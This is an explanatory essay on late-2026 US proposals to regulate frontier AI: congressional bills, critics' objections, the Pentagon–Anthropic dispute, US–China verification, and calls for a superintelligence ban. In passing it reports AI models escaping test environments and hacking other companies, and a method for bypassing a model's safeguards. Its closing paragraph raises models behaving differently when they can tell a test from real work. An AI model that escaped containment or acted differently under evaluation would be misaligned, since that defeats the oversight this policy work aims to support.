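The House bill that Hashim preferred was the FRONTIER Act. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on July 23, seven weeks after releasing a longer draft. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong post, describes that as fast for Congress on any subject. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to his news release, which Targeted News Service carried. The third proposal, the SAFE AI Act, is a discussion draft by Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy.

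All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department. The table follows Hashim and colleagues' December 4 comparison, and a dash means they describe no such provision.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests models | Independent organizations | Independent organizations | Government evaluators placed inside companies |
| Who can block a model | The government | The government, whose approval every release needs | The Commerce Secretary |
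| Limits on pace | No direct limits | No direct limits | CAISI can require limits on the growth of capabilities or on what goes into developing models |
| Liability | – | – | Developers answer for unintended actions their models take against third parties |
| Stronger state laws | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force |
| Starting date | – | – | Emergency orders almost at once, most other measures after 18 months |

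Sponsors of all three bills accept that advanced AI could do very large harm, that developers will not prevent it on their own, and that the government should be able to stop a model before it does damage. They differ in how much they trust the government. The FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so officials could block a dangerous model but would not tell developers in advance what counts as safe. The MONITOR Act would require the most of officials at release, because every advanced model would need a license. Altman suggested a similar requirement in 2023.

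The SAFE AI Act goes furthest in regulating development. Its evaluators would test a model both before the developer used it internally and before release. CAISI could also require "meaningful human oversight" of AI research, which Hashim and colleagues think would let CAISI ban fully automated research. The liability rule would cover cases like the attack on Hugging Face. In her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Rep. Sara Jacobs cited models that escape test environments and hack other companies as evidence that the industry cannot police itself.

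The original FRONTIER Act also aimed to cover development. The U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* states its purpose as "Federal oversight of the development and deployment" of frontier AI. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Trahan, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, counting later modifications. Counting modifications narrows the loophole in compute thresholds that Anderljung, Korinek and colleagues noticed in 2023. But Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reported in December that the company had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than $10^{26}$ operations. The July bill also placed developers in higher tiers according to their spending on AI over three years, a measure similar to the one Ramakrishnan and Ball suggested.

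The biggest weakness of the SAFE AI Act is its timetable. If Congress passed it in January 2027, most of its measures would begin in July 2028, ten months after the end of the period in which Amodei feared a catastrophic attack. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders much sooner, but might have to rely on CAISI's existing voluntary tests to know when an order was necessary. A new regulator needs time to hire evaluators, so a much earlier date might require tests before anyone was ready to run them. Congress could shorten the wait by funding CAISI now and making developers report to it immediately.

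None of the three proposals is close to becoming law. Bills that have not passed by the time the current Congress ends in early January will lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor, and Trump has resisted new safety rules.

The sponsors' position on state laws changed a great deal in six months. Obernolte and Trahan's June draft preempted state laws so broadly that Bullock, who thought it the best federal framework so far, judged it would do more harm than good as written. The July bill also preempted state laws on frontier AI. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, published by the Office of Rep. Obernolte, a supporter of the bill says uniform standards are better than a "fifty-state patchwork". Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a September Senate draft would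 have let the government block unsafe models but would also have overridden state AI laws. By December, all three leading proposals left stronger state laws in place, and Jacobs called hers "a floor – not a ceiling".

California lawmakers soon proposed to go above that floor. On December 7 they introduced bills for a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, safety standards, stronger human oversight and emergency shutdown plans, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). The SAFE AI Act would allow a federal agency to stop fully automated AI research, whereas the California moratorium would itself pause work on self-improving AI.

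## Objections to government power over AI development, 2025 and 2026

The three leading AI proposals in Congress in December 2026 would all let the government stop a dangerous model. Some people object to this power because they think the government would use it too early or abuse it. Others think companies or foreign rivals would make it useless, and some want an outright ban instead.

### Dean Ball's case for reacting to harm

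Dean Ball, the lead writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, is a prominent skeptic of AI regulation. In September 2025 he told the podcaster Robert Wiblin that the chance of superintelligence within 20 years was 80% to 90%. He still thought that a democratic government should mostly react to problems its citizens raise rather than try to anticipate them.

Ball's main fear is that early rules would lock in a bad arrangement. For example, if a few AI companies become enormously rich, open-weight models, which anyone can run, may be one of the few checks on their power, and strict rules that might look prudent today could weaken that check. He admits that open models might instead turn out to be terrible, and says nobody knows enough yet to choose. He also says future models may learn on the job either by consulting a very long record of what they have seen or by changing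 their own weights as they work, and he thinks the two methods would need completely different rules.

Ball adds that a person can bet privately on a forecast, but a government needs much more confidence before it imposes one on millions of people. This argument is weaker than it seems, because a government that lets a company release a risky model also exposes millions of people to the risk that the company's forecast is wrong.

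Ball does support transparency rules, whistleblower protections, and specific defenses against biological attacks, such as screening DNA orders. He opposed California's SB 1047 but later supported SB 53, because reasoning models had impressed him in the meantime. He told Wiblin that government is best suited to catastrophic risks, since markets, insurance and liability may not handle very unlikely disasters well. He therefore disagrees with supporters of oversight mostly about timing.

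The usual reply is that Congress is too slow. Amodei writes that in the several years Congress can take to act, AI could go from an amusing toy to something like a country of geniuses. Whether the delay matters depends on how fast the harm grows. Suppose one kind of AI accident costs \$10 million the first time, and a law takes three years to pass and put into effect. If the cost doubles every year, each accident will cost \$80 million by the time the law takes effect, and waiting was reasonable. If the cost grows tenfold every year, each will cost \$10 billion.

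The events of 2026 partly tested Ball's view. Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials in April. Congress had still passed no law on frontier AI by early December, but in June the administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using Fable 5, a scaled-back version of Mythos that Anthropic had just released. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) recounts that this forced Anthropic to disable both models. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, Ball complained that the government had given about 90 minutes' notice. He also wrote, in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), that the administration's voluntary testing program had become compulsory licensing in practice, and that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get a license.

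Ball treats this as a reason to fear government control of AI. It is also an example of the unprepared reaction that Winter and Bullock warned about. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal think tank, wants mandatory incident reports, powers to investigate and a planned government response in place before the next major incident. A government with those tools could still wait until harm occurs before restricting anyone.

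Europe adopted binding duties for frontier developers before these events, which makes it a useful comparison. The case for waiting will look weaker if European regulators handle the next serious incident more predictably than Washington handled Fable. But if their rules cover the wrong things and prove hard to change, Ball's fear of lock-in will look justified.

Ball's view has moved closer to regulating development. In June 2026 he announced that he was joining OpenAI to work on frontier policy. He said the most consequential decisions, about the internal use of models and recursive self-improvement, would increasingly come before public release, when rules triggered by release do not yet apply. His statement supports the claim that rules must cover development, although he now works for a company they would bind.

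### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A government that can block a model can also threaten to block it for other reasons. The best evidence for this worry is a dispute in which the government was Anthropic's customer rather than its regulator.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the facts of a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. In fall 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to drop all its limits on military use and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare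 and that existing law had not anticipated the mass surveillance AI makes possible.

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide Claude without restrictions. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. The threats implied that Anthropic was both a danger to national security and essential to it. Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defense contractors from doing any business with it, even work unrelated to the military.

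Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two different laws, and the courts reached opposite results. The table draws on the California order and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

| | Federal district court in California, August 27 | Federal appeals court in Washington, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Law the Pentagon used | Section 3252, a military procurement law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
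| Did Anthropic's conduct fit the law's definition of a supply chain risk? | No | Yes, whatever its motives |
| Did the government punish the company for its opinions? | Yes | No, it acted over a contract term |
| Did the government have to give notice before acting? | Yes | No, because the matter was urgent |
| Result | Label struck down | Label upheld, 2 to 1 |

The Pentagon had a real interest at stake. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that the California decision gives too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful uses. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, the appeals court noted that Claude's restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The California court described one such case at the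 Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and said Anthropic worked to fix the problem. The court also found that the Pentagon's version had no technical means of enforcing the two disputed limits, which existed only in the contract.

Judge Rita Lin of the California court pointed out that the Pentagon could have dealt with its concern by choosing another supplier. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch. The government went further, and Lin concluded that it wanted to make an example of a critic. She wrote that national security is "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics".

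The appeals court disagreed about the motive, but its ruling is still worrying for other companies. In its view, the definition of a supply chain risk "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson replied in dissent that Anthropic's replacement would also have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. CCIA, an association of technology companies, likewise warns of more uncertainty for contractors in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

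The appeals ruling may not last. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists it as still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed three major rulings since 2018 that had favored the executive.

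The government needed no law on frontier AI to do any of this, so the dispute does not show that such a law would make abuse worse. Still, a licensing power would have given Hegseth's side a stronger threat, because Anthropic could survive losing its military customers but would soon have little to sell if it could not release new models.

### Narrow grounds, courts and published reasons

Most proposals to prevent such abuse start by limiting the grounds on which officials may act. The two Anthropic rulings suggest that this can work, since the wording of a law can decide whether officials may use it against a company that openly disagrees with them. The government won under a law with a broader definition of a supply chain risk, but the appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with the California court's conclusions under Section 3252, whose definition is narrower.

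Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* proposes a power to pause a release only if the model could cause a set amount of harm, and cites California's SB 53, which sets the threshold at 50 deaths or more than \$1 billion in damage. Regulators could test a model before release but could not interfere with its training. These limits would make it harder to block a model because of its maker's politics, but the power would not cover the internal use of models that now worries Ball. Anthropic's leaked draft bill was even narrower, requiring the danger to be imminent. Each added condition protects companies from officials but makes the power less useful in an emergency.

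Courts are the second safeguard, but they work slowly. Lin's ruling came almost six months after the Pentagon formally labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the appeals court refused to suspend the other label while it considered the case. Willison (2026) quotes an essay in which Ball argues that developers must recover their costs in the few months after a release, before competitors catch up. A company that wins after six months may have lost most of what the model was worth. One solution would be to let officials block a model immediately for, say, 30 days, but require them to present evidence and get a judge's approval to extend the block.

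Judges also tend to defer to officials on national security. The appeals court wrote that the President and the Secretary of War must decide how to balance the risks. A law could require judges to examine the evidence themselves, as Anthropic's draft did, but few judges can interpret tests of a frontier model without expert help.

The Fable order shows why officials should have to publish their standards and reasons. Mishcon de Reya's *Who pulls the plug* reports that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic understood the concern to be about a method for bypassing the model's safeguards, and concluded that other widely available models could already do what the method allowed. If the government had named a standard, outsiders could have checked whether rival models failed it too.

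It would also help to keep the agency that buys AI from controlling its release. According to The Cognitive Revolution, the voluntary testing program is mainly the work of the intelligence agencies, and in practice of the National Security Agency (NSA). The NSA belongs to the department that labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk. CAISI, in the Commerce Department, has no comparable dispute with the company.

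Fear of abuse would be easier to answer if an agency published its criteria and applied them even to a company the president liked. The administration's record in 2026 instead supports that fear, though two cases from one administration cannot show how a permanent regulator would behave.

### Karpf on evaluators inside the companies

Amodei cited bank supervisors as a precedent for his embedded evaluators. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that supervisors are in banks because the law requires it, and that banks listen to them for fear of heavy fines. An evaluator who comes by invitation has neither a legal mandate nor the threat of fines.

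Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. He keeps seeing Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around \$400,000 a year. If an evaluator with the same skills earns a fifth of that, or \$80,000, the evaluator will eventually apply for a job at Anthropic. If evaluators earn as much as the staff, the money will probably come from the company's investors. He compares the likely result to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before Enron collapsed.

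Karpf accepts that Amodei's concern is probably genuine, but points out that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when he made the proposal. He thinks Amodei supports only rules that would give Anthropic an advantage, such as requiring everyone to adopt tests it already uses. This criticism fits some of Anthropic's proposals, including the leaked draft, better than others. Karpf also says Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself. But Amodei had already argued in June that the government should have the power to block models, and in November he asked for evaluators to be required by law.

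The record of METR, the evaluator Amodei named, supports both sides. METR sharply criticized Anthropic's risk report, which a captured evaluator would be unlikely to do, but it admitted having future invitations in mind when it wrote about OpenAI. A company that can withdraw an evaluator's invitation has some influence over it, even without threats.

A law could fix the access problem and part of the pay problem. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside companies, and Congress could fund them through a fee on developers and bar them for two years from joining a company they had inspected. But legal authority would not guarantee results. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had every power Karpf wants but used it too late. When the bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from them, about three times as many as similar banks had.

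Karpf's prediction is easy to check over the next few years. It will look right if embedded evaluators mostly report small problems and then take jobs with the companies they inspected, and wrong if they publish a finding that delays a profitable release and still keep their positions at the company.

### Rivalry with China

The most common political objection to slowing AI down is that China would not slow down too. When Amodei, Altman and Musk spoke in favor of a slowdown in September 2026, Trump said the United States was leading China and he wanted to keep it that way. "Whoever wins AI, wins", he said, as TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* reports. The Chinese government also criticized the calls, describing them as fearmongering from a Cold War playbook, partly because Amodei had also written in his essay that a Chinese lead would pose grave danger to the world.

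The objection is strongest if the American lead is small. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that on December 3 the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. In October, Epoch AI had put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. If American developers slowed down alone and Chinese ones did not, the lead would disappear after this many months:

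| American lead | Americans slow by a quarter | Americans slow by half | Americans stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 12 | 6 | 3 |
| 7 months | 28 | 14 | 7 |

These figures rest on the assumption that Chinese progress does not depend on American progress. Chinese developers learn from American research and products, so an American slowdown would probably slow them somewhat too. American export controls on advanced chips also hold them back. And the gap between public models leaves out stronger models that American companies have not released. But the figures are a good reason to doubt that the United States could slow down sharply on its own for years and stay ahead.

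Most proposed rules would delay companies much less than that. A company can publish a safety plan, report incidents and protect its model weights without giving up its lead, and better protection against theft would help preserve that lead. Even a 30-day test before release would not necessarily slow research, because the company can work on its next model in the meantime. Rivalry is therefore a strong argument against a unilateral limit on the pace of development, but a weak one against disclosure, audits and security rules.

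A separate objection to a power to block releases is that competitors may soon catch up. The security expert Bruce Schneier, quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *The Anthropic ‘Fable’ saga proves* (2026), expects other frontier companies to be a few months behind any new model and open-weight models to be less than a year behind. A government that blocks a dangerous model would therefore have only months before a similar one became available. Those months can still be valuable. When Anthropic withheld Mythos in April, it gave some operators of critical infrastructure early access so they could repair their systems before attackers had a comparable tool.

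### Talks and verification

The United States and China began to talk about AI in autumn 2026. After a summit in September, the US announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios. Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed they needed some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account said AI should stay under human control. The US Treasury Secretary said both leaders wanted humans involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks included that agreement, according to Voice of America.

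This weakens the claim that China will not discuss restraint at all, though it falls far short of a limit on the pace of AI development. The two governments may still worry about different things. Ball thinks the Chinese state has so far been more concerned about AI's effect on jobs than about catastrophe.

Any serious agreement would need verification. Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, thinks verification is possible because so few companies can supply the equipment. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes nearly all the most advanced chips and depends on machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. The largest data centers use as much power as a small city, and the Federation of American Scientists used free satellite images to follow the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates.

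Satellite images can reveal a data center but not whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions. To find out, inspectors would need access to the computers or their records, and each government would fear that the other's inspectors were spies. Miotti also concedes that better algorithms and smaller chips may make monitoring impossible within a few years.

Verification can be useful without being perfect. Suppose both countries agree to advance at half speed, and one secretly returns to full speed. If inspectors discover this after four months, the cheater has gained two months of normal progress, and the other country can then speed up too. An agreement is reasonable if neither country thinks a two-month gain would be decisive. The agreement is much riskier if AI research speeds itself up, because a country could then gain a great deal in four months.

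Governments would learn more from a joint trial at a few data centers than from further argument about whether inspection can work. If inspectors could estimate how the computers were being used without seeing trade secrets, and China agreed to host them, the objection would lose most of its force. It would be stronger if China refused all inspection, or if Chinese developers kept up their pace while American ones slowed down.

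### The case for prohibition

Some critics think all these rules are too weak. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be safe and the public strongly supported it. The statement's backers included leading AI scientists and political opponents such as Susan Rice, a former national security adviser to President Obama, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump. Miotti adds that more than 150 lawmakers in Britain and Canada have warned of the danger and called for binding limits, up to a ban.

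In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposed limits on AI development. He thinks the danger comes from systems that are highly autonomous, general and intelligent all at once. Governments would cap the computation used to train and run a model, and impose much heavier liability for systems that combine all three qualities. Developers could still build powerful tools that lack at least one of them, such as a program that designs proteins but cannot pursue goals of its own.

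Miotti argues that tests before release miss the main danger, because superintelligent systems would pursue their own goals and nobody knows how to control them. Even if one company solved this problem, another could go ahead without the solution. He wants the United States to ban the development of superintelligence at home and then build an international agreement whose members would use export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence against any country that tried to develop it.

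Miotti takes encouragement from the history of nuclear weapons, which no country has used in war since 1945. But nine countries now have them, so the precedent is better evidence that governments can refrain from using a weapon than that they can stop one another from building it. Miotti says a single country that built superintelligence could doom everyone, so his treaty would have to succeed where nuclear nonproliferation partly failed.

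Governments that ban superintelligence must also define where it begins and stop developers before they reach that point. Inspectors could measure compliance with Aguirre's caps, but governments would have to keep lowering the caps as methods improve. The California proposal for a moratorium on self-improving AI has a more specific target, which may be more suitable if the danger comes mainly from AI that develops its own successors.

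The harm a ban does depends on how long it lasts. If advanced AI would lengthen lives as much as Jones's hopeful case assumes, a 20-year ban would have to reduce the danger far more than a one-year pause to be worthwhile, unless specialized tools could provide most of the medical benefit, as Aguirre hopes. A ban would also require wider government powers than any other proposal here, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is a reason to worry about such powers.

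Supporters of a ban can fairly answer that pacing depends on many of the same things, including a treaty, inspectors and a government that uses its power honestly. The main difference is that Amodei expects the extra time to produce working methods of control, while Miotti does not expect any. Experiments could help settle this. A long ban would be hard to defend if weak models could reliably catch faults that researchers had deliberately trained into much stronger ones, and if new models kept behaving well when they could not tell a test from real work. But if researchers find each generation harder to monitor than the last, pacing will seem only to delay the danger.
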